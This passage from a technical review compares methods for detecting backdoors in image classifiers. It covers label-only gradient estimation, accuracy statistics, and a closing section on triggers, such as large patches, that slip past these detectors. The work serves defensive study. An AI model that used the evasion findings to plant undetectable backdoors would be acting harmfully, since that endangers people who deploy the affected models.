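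The second lemma deals with kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the labels of the training images, giving more weight to those close to the input. When most of the training images are poisoned, the perturbation moves the input towards them. The poisoned images all have the same pixels under the trigger, so the perturbation moves those pixels to the trigger's values. The images differ everywhere else, so their effects there cancel on average and, according to the lemma, the expected perturbation outside the trigger is zero.

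An expected change of zero outside the trigger doesn't mean that each picture changes little there. In one case that the proof covers, each pixel outside the trigger moves to its average brightness. If that average is 0.5, the pixel changes by +0.3 in a picture where its value was 0.2 and by −0.3 in one where it was 0.8. These changes average to zero, but neither is small. AEVA measures one picture at a time, so the lemma doesn't show that any single perturbation is concentrated.

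Both lemmas also assume unlimited poisoned images and a fixed number of clean ones. In that limit, the linear model puts all its weight on the trigger and ignores the rest of the picture, so a customer would notice at once that it was useless. Guo and colleagues poisoned about 10% of the training data in their experiments. They mention a theory in which infinitely wide neural networks behave like kernel models, but acknowledge that the lemma does not directly address deep networks.

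The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 square as the trigger. The square covered 1.6% of the image and worked 99.87% of the time. The researchers computed perturbations towards the target class and towards clean classes, and scaled each so that its absolute values added up to 1. Most of the total lay in a few places for the target class, but was spread over the image for clean classes. They call this concentration the adversarial singularity phenomenon.

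The trigger's pixels don't have to be adjacent for this to work. In a small test, Guo and colleagues planted triggers made of scattered pixels in ten CIFAR-10 models, and AEVA identified the target class in all ten.

### One peak and the largest of several

The adversarial peak is the largest value in the normalised perturbation. A perturbation spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image has a peak of 1/3,072, or about 0.0003. One spread evenly over the 48 values of a 4 × 4 square has a peak of 1/48, or about 0.02, 64 times as high.

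Real peaks overlap more than that. Guo and colleagues sampled 1,000 perturbations from the same experimental setup and found that about 47% of the peaks for target classes fell within the range for clean classes. They explain that some pictures are easy to push into another class without the backdoor.

A single picture is therefore weak evidence, so AEVA takes the largest peak over several. Let T be the highest peak seen for clean classes. If each picture has a 0.47 chance of giving the target class a peak below T, the chance that all k pictures do is 0.47ᵏ. For six pictures that is 0.011, so AEVA would miss a target class about 1% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues put the chance of a distinguishing peak at around 60%, though the 47% figure implies 53%. The discrepancy matters little, since at 60% the miss rate with six pictures would be 0.4%.

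The multiplication is a bigger concern because it assumes the pictures are independent. Suppose a picture stays below T with probability 0.04 in half of all backdoored models and 0.90 in the other half. The average is still 0.47, but six pictures would miss 53% of the models in the second half and 27% of all the models. The 47% comes from one kind of network with one kind of trigger, so we can't rule out such differences between models. Pictures of the same class may also fail together. For example, a white sticker changes little in a corner that is already bright, and an inspector's aeroplane photographs might all have bright skies.

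AEVA's actual procedure leaves more room for error than this calculation because it uses 40 pictures of each class. Even a model with a 0.90 chance of going undetected on each picture would go undetected on all 40 only about 1.5% of the time. But using more pictures also raises the largest peak for clean classes, so the inspector can't reuse the T found with fewer pictures.

### Finding the slope from labels

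To compute a perturbation, the inspector needs the model's gradient, which a label alone doesn't provide. AEVA estimates it with a method adapted from HopSkipJump, a 2020 label-only attack that first moves the image to the decision boundary.

For a picture x and a candidate class c, the inspector picks a genuine picture x_c that the model assigns to c and blends the two:

x ← (1 − α) · x + α · x_c

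At α = 0 the model returns the original class, and at α = 1 it returns c. A binary search between these values finds an α where the answer changes to c. If the model returns c at 0.5 but not at 0.25, the inspector tries 0.375 next. Ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.001. The blend may pass through a third class, but the search still works because it checks only whether the answer is c.

At the boundary, the inspector adds faint random noise to the picture N times and records S, which is +1 if the model returns c and −1 if it returns anything else. The slope estimate is

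(1/N) · Σᵢ ( S(x + δuᵢ) − S̄ ) · uᵢ

where u₁ to u_N are the noise images, δ is their strength and S̄ is the average of the N answers. Guo and colleagues use 200 samples and a δ of 0.01. Suppose 110 of the 200 noisy copies land in class c. Then S̄ is (110 − 90)/200 = 0.1, so the estimate adds the 110 successful noise images with weight 0.9 and subtracts the other 90 with weight 1.1. If the picture were far from the boundary, all 200 answers would be −1, S̄ would also be −1, and every weight would be zero.

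HopSkipJump then moves the picture a step along the estimated slope, further into class c. A new binary search brings it back to the boundary at a point closer to the original picture, and the cycle repeats. The change to the picture starts as a faint copy of x_c spread over the whole image and shrinks with each round. In a backdoored model, the smallest change that reaches the target class is in the trigger's pixels, so the remaining change should be mostly there.

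The average of the estimate provably points along the true slope as δ approaches zero, but a single estimate is much rougher. With 200 noise images and 3,072 colour values, its cosine similarity to the true slope is only about 0.2. For the 64 × 64 images of Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it is about 0.1. The search can still work because the errors partly cancel over many rounds.

AEVA handles the size penalty loosely, dividing each slope estimate by the sum of its absolute values. This fixes the length of the step but doesn't favour solutions with few non-zero values, so any concentration in the result seems to come mainly from the model and the search path.

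The small δ also causes a problem if the camera unit accepts pictures only through its own lens. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. A device that accepts image files will round the noise to whole levels but should still respond to it. A lens and sensor add noise larger than 0.01, so the inspector would have to find a way to feed images in directly.

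The ±1 answer also omits which other class the model returned. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) constructs families of models in which knowing that class greatly reduces the queries needed to find a functional trigger, so AEVA may not use labels as efficiently as possible.

### From peaks to a verdict

AEVA scores each candidate class c by going through the other classes one at a time. It computes a perturbation towards c for each of the 40 pictures in a class and keeps the largest peak from that class. The score of c is the sum of these peaks. In a ten-class model, each score comes from 360 perturbations, 40 for each of the nine other classes.

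Adding the largest peaks across classes reduces the influence of a single odd picture. Suppose a clean class typically has a largest peak of 0.01 in each of the nine classes, which gives it a score of 0.09. One unusually vulnerable picture with a peak of 0.05 raises that score only to 0.13. If the target class has largest peaks of about 0.03 in all nine classes, its score is about 0.27.

The printed algorithm takes the largest value of the perturbation, omitting the absolute value and the division by total size that Guo and colleagues use in their analysis. An inspector who writes their own version should include both. Without the absolute value, a black trigger could go unnoticed because darkening pixels produces negative changes.

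AEVA finds outliers using the same median absolute deviation as Neural Cleanse, but it treats large scores as suspicious instead of small ones. Its cutoff is 4, which Guo and colleagues chose on a separate set of backdoored and clean models. Suppose nine clean classes score 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, and the target class scores 0.27. The median is 0.105 and the scaled deviation is 0.022, so the target class has an anomaly index of 7.4. If the last class were instead a clean one with a score of 0.18, its index would be 3.4, which is above the usual cutoff of 2 but below AEVA's.

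As before, the index can't flag a two-class model, and AEVA has no second rule like B3D's quarter rule to make up for it.

Several triggers for the same target class weaken the peak, because the perturbation may be spread across them. In tests on Tiny ImageNet, AEVA identified 81.7% of the models with two triggers for one class and 48.3% of those with three. Replacing the peak with the sum of the five largest values raised these figures to 93.3% and 88.3%, with no loss of accuracy on clean classes. An inspector can compute both the peak and the sum from the same perturbations, without extra queries.

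### The pictures AEVA needs

AEVA needs no model output beyond the label, but it does need clean data. Guo and colleagues assume that the inspector has 40 clean images of each class, which comes to 400 for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

In an appendix test on 240 backdoored and 240 clean Tiny ImageNet models, AEVA needed 32 images per class to perform at its best. This fits the way the method works, since with fewer images the largest peak is more likely to fall in the clean range.

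The second test varied how many classes the inspector has images for. On 60 Tiny ImageNet models with 4 × 4 BadNets triggers, AEVA found the backdoor in most cases with images from only eight of the 200 classes. Anomaly indices tend to be low when few classes are available. Clean models always passed, so all the errors were missed backdoors, and passing this reduced test is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

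An inspector who has source pictures from eight classes still needs pictures of the others, because each candidate class takes a turn as c and the blending step needs at least one picture that the model assigns to c. This picture doesn't have to be as good as the source pictures, because it only marks a point on the far side of the boundary. An image from a generator or the web might do, if the model labels it c. An inspector with good pictures of eight kinds of road sign could try to fill in the other 35 this way.

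### A quick test for faint triggers

AEVA looks for concentrated changes, so it is poorly suited to detecting a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. Guo and colleagues argue that random noise can reveal such a backdoor. If a barely visible pattern can change the model's answer, every ordinary picture must be close to the boundary of the target class, so noise should push many of them over it.

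They checked this on CIFAR-10 with trigger patterns at 10% opacity and random noise of strength 0.025. The noise changed the classification of 67.8% of ordinary pictures when the model's trigger covered the whole image, 6.4% when it was 16 × 16 pixels, and 1.4% when it was 4 × 4. For a model without a backdoor, the figure was 0.2%.

This test needs only labels and two queries per picture, one with noise and one without. If many answers change to the same class, that class is the likely target. A clean model trained on less data or without augmentation could also change its answer on several percent of pictures, which makes the result for 16 × 16 patterns less useful. Comparing the suspect model with a clean model for a similar task would help.

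### Simulating a rare event

Le Roux, Kallas and Furon (2024), in *REStore*, return to searching for a trigger. They observe that a random change to a picture almost never activates a backdoor, and use Importance Splitting, a method for simulating events too rare to find by plain sampling. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* had already applied this method to neural networks, in a test that estimates how often random corruption makes a network fail and accepts the network as locally robust if the estimate is below a critical level.

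Importance Splitting divides one unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. Suppose one random patch in a million works. Plain sampling would take about a million tries to find one. With splitting, the inspector starts with 1,000 random patches, scores them and discards the worse half. The inspector then replaces the discarded patches with slightly altered copies of the survivors, accepting only copies that score at least as well as that round's cut-off. After 20 rounds, the remaining patches are about as good as the best one in a million, because ½²⁰ is roughly one in a million. By then the inspector has created about 11,000 patches, plus any rejected copies.

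The search returns a set of working patches and an estimate of how rare they are. If working patches are far more common for one class than for the others, that class is suspect. The search doesn't estimate gradients, so it doesn't need to bring images to a decision boundary.

Le Roux and colleagues cover models that return raw scores, probabilities or only the winning label. With raw scores or probabilities, a patch can score better without changing any label. With labels alone, the search has to score a patch by counting, for example, how many images in a batch it sends to class c. This brings back some of the difficulty from B3D and DeBackdoor. If none of the 1,000 starting patches sends any images to c, they all tie, and the search has no basis for choosing which half to keep.

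When most patches flip no images, splitting works better than a search that follows one patch, because it needs only a few of its starting patches to flip an image or two. This is plausible in a backdoored model, which usually responds to many triggers besides the planted one. Larger batches help, since a patch that works on 1% of images has about a 72% chance of scoring zero on a batch of 32, but only about a 13% chance on a batch of 200. Querying several noisy copies of each image would also produce finer scores, but would take more queries.

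In his keynote slides, *Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence*, Kallas (2025) reports a true-positive rate above 95% and a false-positive rate below 3% for REStore. He does not give separate figures for models that return labels, probabilities or raw scores, so the rates for labels alone could be lower. Le Roux and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the face dataset CASIA-WebFace.

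Kallas also says that REStore needs no weights or training set. But it perturbs input images, so the inspector presumably has to supply some, and they should be balanced across the model's classes, as in any other search.

### A score or a usable trigger

AEVA scores each class to identify which is suspect. It doesn't produce a patch that the inspector can add to new images to confirm the finding, because each perturbation is made for one image and may not work on others. REStore returns the likely target class and a reconstructed trigger, which the inspector can test on images left out of the search.

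A recovered trigger also lets the customer keep using the model. If the model returns only labels, the filter that Dong and colleagues built from a recovered trigger would reject every picture assigned to the target class, including genuine ones. REStore instead removes the trigger from each incoming picture before the model classifies it. For a small sticker, this could be as simple as painting over it. The model then labels a stop sign that carried the sticker as a stop sign, and still labels genuine speed-limit signs correctly. Kallas shows cleaned examples for BadNets patches, a wave pattern over the whole picture and WaNet, the attack that bends pictures.

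If the inspector only needs to know whether a model has a backdoor, more evidence supports AEVA than REStore. Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on 720 backdoored and 720 clean models using only their labels, and report at least 86.7% accuracy for every combination of attack and dataset. REStore is the better choice if the inspector has to show someone a working trigger, or if the customer has no replacement for the model.

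An inspector who has run AEVA can also try to build a trigger from its results. Averaging the perturbations μ for the suspect class gives a map whose brightest spots are where a patch should go. The patch's colours have to come from the changed images x + μ, because μ is only the difference from the original image x. If the trigger is white (1.0), a pixel that was 0.2 gets a μ of 0.8 and one that was 0.7 gets 0.3, but both end up at 1.0.

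The inspector then stamps this patch on other pictures and counts how many the model assigns to the suspect class. If the count is above zero, the search that stalled at the start can now begin from this patch, using the annealing of Popovic and colleagues on the ordinary attack success rate. If the resulting patch reaches a 95% success rate on pictures that neither search has used, the inspector has the same kind of evidence as someone with access to the probabilities.

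## How much detection accuracy is lost

Published scores suggest that detectors lose almost no accuracy without gradients, but the scores can't be ranked against each other. Dong and colleagues report that B3D, using only queries, judged 97.5% of their CIFAR-10 models correctly, compared with 95.0% for Neural Cleanse, which uses gradients. AEVA, which uses only the model's predicted labels, correctly identified 91.7% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models in its own tests. The researchers trained different models, mixed clean and backdoored ones in different proportions, and defined a correct verdict differently. Better evidence comes from studies that ran several detectors on the same models and reported enough detail to score them all by one rule.

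### Two ways to score the same search

Suppose an attacker targets class 0 of a ten-class model and the search flags classes 0 and 9. Dong and colleagues count this as correct because the model does have a backdoor. Guo and colleagues, who developed AEVA, would count it as an error because they require a detector to flag only the target class. The rest of this comparison calls the first rule lenient and the second strict.

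Dong and colleagues tested four sets of models. In each set, a quarter of the models were clean and the rest had a BadNets backdoor with a small patch as the trigger. Three sets used ResNet-18, with 200 models for CIFAR-10, 172 for the German road signs (GTSRB) and 200 for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The fourth set had 200 VGG-16 models for CIFAR-10. They ran Neural Cleanse, TABOR, B3D and B3D-SS on every model. TABOR's official code had not been released, so its scores come from an unofficial version.

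For each set, the paper gives the number of models with each outcome, which is enough to recompute the accuracy under the strict rule. The table shows both scores in percent.

| Models | Rule | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | B3D | B3D-SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Lenient | 95.0 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Strict | 89.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | Lenient | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
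| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | Strict | 71.5 | 69.2 | 66.3 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | Lenient | 96.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | Strict | 95.5 | 92.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Lenient | 98.5 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Strict | 90.0 | 89.0 | 81.0 | 68.5 |

On the road signs, all four searches were perfect by the lenient rule, but none scored above 71.5% by the strict one. On the VGG-16 models, B3D-SS scored half a point higher than B3D by the lenient rule but 12.5 points lower by the strict rule. The lenient VGG-16 scores are also more generous than the others, because they include backdoored models in which the search flagged only innocent classes (three for Neural Cleanse, four for B3D and six for B3D-SS).

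Adding up the four sets shows where the errors are. Together they contain 193 clean and 579 backdoored models.

| Error | Models at risk | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | B3D | B3D-SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a clean model | 193 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Passed a backdoored model as clean | 579 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Flagged an innocent class in a backdoored model | 579 | 79 | 90 | 108 | 143 |

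B3D, which uses no gradients, and B3D-SS, which also uses no clean data, rarely miss a backdoored model. Of 579 such models, B3D missed 16 and B3D-SS missed 12, compared with 10 for Neural Cleanse. The main loss is in identifying which class the attacker chose. Neural Cleanse flagged a wrong class in 14% of the backdoored models, B3D in 19% and B3D-SS in 25%.

### Whether the extra classes are mistakes

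The road-sign results suggest that the extra flagged classes really are easy to reach with a small patch, and are not errors of the outlier test. None of the four searches flagged any of the 1,849 classes in the clean models (43 models with 43 classes each). In the 129 backdoored models, Neural Cleanse flagged an innocent class 49 times and B3D 58 times. A single tiny mask for the target class barely changes the median or the spread of 43 mask sizes, so the outlier test was about as strict for these models as for the clean ones. The innocent classes must have become easier to reach when the attacker poisoned the training data.

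Dong and colleagues likewise conclude that poisoning the data for one class can affect others. They examined a CIFAR-10 model in which B3D had flagged the target class, 0, and class 9, and found that both recovered triggers worked.

The choice of rule therefore depends on the inspector's purpose. A customer deciding whether to deploy a model needs the lenient score, since an accidental backdoor is also a reason to reject the model. The strict score matters more to someone who has to repair the model or tell the vendor which class was attacked. That person could name the class with the smallest mask, but the published counts don't show how often that would be correct.

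The scores also depend on the proportion of backdoored models. Three quarters of the models in each set had a backdoor, so a detector that flagged every model would score 75% under the lenient rule. Neural Cleanse detected 98.7% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 ResNets and correctly identified 84% of the clean ones. With equal numbers of backdoored and clean models, as in the AEVA tests, its lenient score would be 91.3% instead of 95.0%, while B3D's would be 97.0%.

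### Differences that could be chance

A detector with a true accuracy of 95% will usually score between 92% and 98% on a test of 200 models. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, and about 19 results in 20 fall within two standard errors of the true value.

The difference between two detectors is even less certain, because both scores vary. On the CIFAR-10 ResNets, B3D was 2.5 points ahead of Neural Cleanse by the lenient rule, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. Both detectors searched the same models, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but the paper doesn't show which models each detector got wrong, so this standard error is calculated as if they had searched separate sets.

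B3D must have been right on at least seven models that Neural Cleanse got wrong, six of them clean, and wrong on at least two that Neural Cleanse got right. If the two detectors were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to two about 18% of the time. So these results are not good evidence that B3D is more accurate than Neural Cleanse. Under the lenient rule, no two of the four searches differ by more than two standard errors on any set of models.

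By the strict rule, Neural Cleanse and B3D tied on the CIFAR-10 ResNets and on ImageNet. Neural Cleanse led by 5.2 points on the road signs, with a standard error of 5.0. Its lead was larger than chance would easily explain only on the VGG-16 models, where it was 9 points with a standard error of 3.5. Over all 772 models, Neural Cleanse scored 87.0% and B3D 83.5%, a difference of just under two standard errors. Working without gradients therefore probably lowers strict accuracy by a few points, and the loss depends on the architecture. The near tie between ABS and the single-colour square search of Zhang, Chen and colleagues also suggests a small loss.

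Even tests of 200 models are too small to settle differences of this size. Researchers would need more than 400 models per detector to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 95% accuracy from 90%. Standard errors also account only for chance variation in which models the researchers trained, not for the change from CIFAR-10 to an inspector's own task. The gap between the ResNet and VGG-16 results suggests that such changes can matter more than chance variation.

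### False alarms on clean models

On the 50 clean CIFAR-10 ResNets, Neural Cleanse raised eight false alarms, TABOR four, B3D two and B3D-SS three. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the faint triggers that the soft mask in Neural Cleanse allows. TABOR also uses a soft mask, but with extra penalties.

The explanation fits these models, but the effect seems to be much weaker elsewhere. No search flagged any clean road-sign model. On ImageNet, the searches flagged two, one, none and one of the 50 clean models, in the same order as before. On the VGG-16 models, they flagged one, one, one and three. A faint mask causes a false alarm only if it is much smaller than the masks of the other classes, so the effect also depends on how much those masks vary.

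The difference between Neural Cleanse's eight false alarms and B3D's two is borderline statistically significant. If the true rates were equal, two separate samples of 50 models would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about 9% of the time. That probability falls to 3% if both of B3D's false alarms were on models that Neural Cleanse also flagged.

A few percentage points in the false-alarm rate make a large difference when backdoors are rare. Across all four sets, Neural Cleanse flagged 5.7% of the clean models and B3D flagged 1.6%. If an organization inspected 10,000 downloaded models and 100 of them had backdoors, Neural Cleanse would flag about 98 of those and about 560 clean ones, so only 15% of its alarms would be real. B3D would flag about 97 backdoored models and 150 clean ones, so 39% would be real.

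B3D's advantage in this example is based on only three false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.5%. At 4.5%, only about 18% of the alarms would be real. In either case, an alarm justifies further tests, such as a second search by another method, but does not yet justify accusing the vendor.

### Losing the clean data

B3D and B3D-SS run the same search, but B3D-SS uses synthetic images, so the gap between them measures how much accuracy is lost without clean data. By the strict rule, the gap was two models out of 200 on the CIFAR-10 ResNets and one out of 172 on the road signs. On ImageNet it was seven out of 200, or 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4. The BigGAN images probably made the ImageNet test favourable to B3D-SS.

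On the VGG-16 models, B3D-SS was 12.5 points behind B3D and 21.5 points behind Neural Cleanse. The 21.5-point gap is too large to be due to chance, and most of it probably comes from the inflated masks that synthetic images produced on this architecture. This is a reason to test the method first on a model with the same architecture as the suspect one, even if the dataset differs.

There is less evidence for an inspector who has gradients but no clean data. DeepInspect's perfect score on models with a single target class comes from only five infected models, and a detector that missed 45% of backdoored models would still catch all five about one time in 20. The road-sign test by Chen and colleagues, in which DeepInspect beat Neural Cleanse on the same inverted images, is more informative. Dong and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Popovic and colleagues all left DeepInspect out of their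 comparisons.

A few clean images may work nearly as well as a full set. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) tested this in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, using a detector that relies on gradients but doesn't compare classes with each other. For each clean image in a class, they search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, then measure the share of the class's other clean images that the model also misclassifies after the same change. The average of these shares is the expected transferability (ET).

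The cutoff for ET is always one half, and a short argument explains why. Take two random images from the same class. Let P₂ be the probability that the change found for each image also works on the other, and P₀ the probability that neither change works on the other image. In the remaining cases the change works in one direction only, and by symmetry each direction is equally likely. So

ET = P₂ + ½ (1 − P₂ − P₀) = ½ + ½ (P₂ − P₀)

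In a clean model, the smallest change for one picture rarely works on another, so P₀ is large. If P₂ = 0.05 and P₀ = 0.80, ET is 0.125. In a backdoored model, the planted trigger is often the smallest change for both pictures. If P₂ = 0.80 and P₀ = 0.10, ET is 0.85. The inspector can judge each class separately, so the test also works on models with only two classes.

Xiang and colleagues used 20 clean images per class in most of their experiments. They repeated the test with fewer images on 45 backdoored and 45 clean two-class models made from CIFAR-10. Accuracy was still relatively good with five images per class. With two, the smallest number for which ET can be computed, the test detected about 80% of the backdoors and falsely flagged fewer than 10% of the clean models. Because the test included only 45 backdoored models, the true detection rate with two images could be from about 65%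 to 90%. Xiang and colleagues add that a defender who can synthesize images may not need to collect any.

### Labels only

*AEVA* includes the largest of these tests. Guo and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes and the same image size) and Tiny ImageNet. For each dataset, they trained 240 clean and 240 backdoored models across five architectures, with 60 backdoored models for each of four kinds of attack. Unlike Dong and colleagues, they trained all the models with data augmentation.

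Under the strict rule, AEVA correctly identified 220 of the 240 backdoored CIFAR-10 models (91.7%) and 232 of 240 (96.7%) for each of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It correctly labeled 95.4% of the clean models as clean for CIFAR-10, 97.5% for CIFAR-100 and 99.2% for Tiny ImageNet.

The published CIFAR-10 figures for B3D and AEVA aren't directly comparable, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost when a detector sees only labels instead of probabilities. B3D, which uses probabilities, scores 97.5%, and AEVA, which uses labels, scores 91.7%, but B3D's figure includes clean models and uses the lenient rule. On the backdoored CIFAR-10 ResNets alone, B3D's strict score is 130 out of 150, or 86.7%, which is lower than AEVA's. This doesn't show that AEVA is more accurate, because the models were trained differently and the patches differed in size. Guo and colleagues planted 4 × 4 pixel patches,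 while those in the B3D tests were one to three pixels wide.

Guo and colleagues compared AEVA with two gradient methods, Neural Cleanse and DL-TND, on their own models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed DL-TND for inspectors with few clean images. It looks for one trigger that works on a whole group of images and a separate trigger for each image, then checks whether the two kinds have similar effects inside the network. The table gives the accuracy in percent and the AUC, both averaged over the four attacks.

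| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | DL-TND | AEVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 (0.975) | 99.2 (0.998) | 93.7 (0.959) |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.4 (0.973) | 99.6 (1.000) | 97.0 (0.983) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 94.8 (0.973) | 99.3 (0.999) | 98.0 (0.989) |

AEVA scored 1.5 points below Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points above it on CIFAR-100, both well within sampling error. On Tiny ImageNet it scored 3.2 points higher, a little more than two and a half standard errors. So AEVA matched a standard gradient search on these models using only their output labels.

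DL-TND, a more accurate gradient-based detector than Neural Cleanse, beat AEVA by an average of 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points on CIFAR-100, and both differences exceed sampling error. The gap on Tiny ImageNet was 1.3 points, which chance could explain. DL-TND did better than AEVA on each of the four attacks in all three datasets. An inspector who has the weights and a few clean images would therefore give up some accuracy by treating the model as a black box.

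AEVA seems to work better on models with more classes. Its detection rate for backdoored models rose by five points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, slightly more than two standard errors, although the image and trigger sizes were the same. This is probably because the outlier test has only nine innocent classes for comparison in a CIFAR-10 model but 99 in a CIFAR-100 model.

AEVA's cutoff of 4 may not suit a model from another field, and an inspector with a single model can't check whether it does. AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it is the fairer way to compare methods. But accuracy is closer to what an inspector would experience, and a poorly chosen cutoff would lower it.

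### Tests by other researchers

In 2025, Popovic and colleagues tested B3D and AEVA on the same models. They developed neither method, but the comparison isn't neutral because they wanted to show that their own method, DeBackdoor, is better. The models came from the Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organizers had trained the backdoored ones with patches or faint blended patterns. The set covered small networks for MNIST, Wide ResNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and, for GTSRB, vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and process them the way language models process words.

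The competition's three tasks were to detect backdoored models, name the target class and reconstruct the trigger. DeBackdoor did better than B3D and AEVA on all three. It also beat three detectors with more access, including Neural Cleanse, and all 39 entries in the competition. The best entry had used a classifier trained on the parameters of 1,000 models already labelled as clean or backdoored, a resource few inspectors have.

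DeBackdoor separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly (AUC 1.0) on every dataset except MNIST, where the patches were oversized and the AUC for patch triggers was 0.9. Each score comes from 125 clean and 62 backdoored models. A detector that missed 5% of backdoored models would have only about a 1 in 24 chance of catching all 62, so the true miss rate is probably below 5%, at least for models of this kind.

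DeBackdoor also identified the right target class for every backdoored model except those with patches on MNIST, where it was right 94.4% of the time. B3D did worst on this same test under the strict rule. The two methods' scores aren't directly comparable, because DeBackdoor reports only its best class and so can't be penalized for reporting a second one.

DeBackdoor had two advantages in this comparison that an inspector couldn't count on. Popovic and colleagues tuned its batch size, number of steps and smoothing parameter on a subset of the challenge models, whereas B3D and AEVA used settings that their developers had chosen for other models. DeBackdoor also searched with templates for patches and blended patterns, the two kinds of trigger in the challenge. B3D and AEVA did far worse on an attack that bends the image, but that result reflects the kinds of backdoor they can find more than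 their accuracy on patches.

A second comparison sets DeBackdoor against detectors that use gradients. On models with a patch trigger that works on any class, DeBackdoor caught every backdoored model and raised no false alarms across four combinations of dataset and architecture. Neural Cleanse caught 75% to 100%, depending on the combination. However, most of the figures for the older detectors come from the FreeEagle study by Fu and colleagues, while Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on new models they trained with that study's code, so the detectors were not all tested on the same models. This weakens the comparison only slightly where the gap is 25 points, as on the ImageNet subset, but more seriously where it is 10, as on CIFAR-10.

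*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports even better scores for BPROM, a detector that needs only output probabilities and a modest clean set. BPROM uses visual prompting instead of searching for a trigger. It surrounds small pictures from an unrelated dataset with a border of adjustable noise, then optimizes the border until the suspect model classifies those pictures as well as it can. A backdoored model adapts less well to the new task because its target class shares a boundary with every other class. To detect this difference, the inspector trains about 20 small clean and backdoored models, adapts them in the same way, and trains a classifier on their outputs.

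With a clean set equal to 10% of the test data, BPROM had an AUC of 1.0 for all eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and averaged 0.983 on GTSRB. For ResNet-18 models on Tiny ImageNet, the text gives an average of 0.899, but the scores for the seven individual attacks average 0.979. Each test used 30 clean and 30 backdoored models. A detector that missed 10% of backdoored models would catch all 30 about one time in 24, so a detector with a perfect score on a set this small could still miss a fair number of backdoored models.

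Huang and colleagues also compared BPROM with ten other defences, but the comparison is less useful than its size suggests because most of these look for triggered inputs or poisoned training images rather than judge a whole model. The main results include no scores for B3D or AEVA. BPROM did badly on one set of CIFAR-10 models whose trigger was a faint blended pattern. Its AUC was only 0.607 when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data, although the trigger worked 99.6% of the time. When the attacker had poisoned 10%, the AUC was 0.933.

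BPROM did worse without clean images from the model's own task, but it still worked to some extent. With a single small comparison model, its F1 score was 0.81 for CIFAR-10 and 0.75 for GTSRB. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of backdoored models that the detector catches, and its maximum is 1. If half the models have a backdoor, flagging every model gives an F1 score of 0.67.

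## Backdoors these searches miss

Nearly all the models behind these accuracy figures had a backdoor triggered by a small patch that looks the same in every picture and makes the model assign images of any class to a single target class. The searches depend on these properties to different degrees. If a backdoor lacks one of them, a detector that is normally right more than 90% of the time may do no better than guessing, even though the trigger still works on almost every picture.

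### Large triggers

Neural Cleanse and B3D look for a class that needs a much smaller mask than the others. The target class never needs a mask larger than the planted trigger, but a large trigger can be bigger than the masks clean classes need. A 16 × 16 square on a 32 × 32 road sign image covers 256 pixels. In the query-based searches on CIFAR-10 models, which also use 32 × 32 images, clean classes needed mask sizes of only about 26 to 62. These methods can therefore detect a large trigger only if the model also responds to a small part of it.

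This probably explains why Neural Cleanse missed the 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 squares when Chen and colleagues ran it on inverted road-sign images. Its anomaly index tended to fall as the trigger grew. Neural Cleanse also missed the 2 × 2 square, but the inverted images are a more likely cause of that, because it flagged the target class in all 43 road-sign models with 2 × 2 triggers that Dong and colleagues inspected with real images. DeepInspect found every square in the test, but Chen and colleagues still list large triggers among the attacks it should handle better.

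AEVA can miss large triggers because it looks for a change concentrated on a few pixels. A change spread evenly over a 14 × 14 colour patch has a peak of 1/588 of the total, about a twelfth of the peak for a 4 × 4 patch, so it is much harder to tell apart from the peaks of clean classes. Guo and colleagues trained 60 backdoored Tiny ImageNet models for each trigger size and attack type. For triggers smaller than 14 × 14 (4.8% of the picture), AEVA was right on at least 71.7% of the models. With larger triggers, it could no longer identify the target class.

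Guo and colleagues reply that their noise test exposes large faint triggers and that people can easily see large solid ones. But people notice a solid trigger only if they look at the images, and nobody checks each frame that a car's camera sends to a sign classifier. The Post-it note that fooled Gu and colleagues' network was plainly visible.

A trigger's size is only a rough guide to whether these searches will miss it. Dong and colleagues planted three 15 × 15 patterns in ImageNet models, with 50 models for each pattern. B3D wrongly judged seven models with the first pattern to be clean, one with the second and none with the third. The masks it recovered averaged 86 pixels for the first pattern, compared with 57 and 23 for the other two. Neural Cleanse, which uses gradients, missed five, one and none of the same models, so the problem lies in comparing mask sizes rather than in working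 without gradients. The models seem to recognize some patterns from a few pixels and others only from a larger part.

### Several target classes

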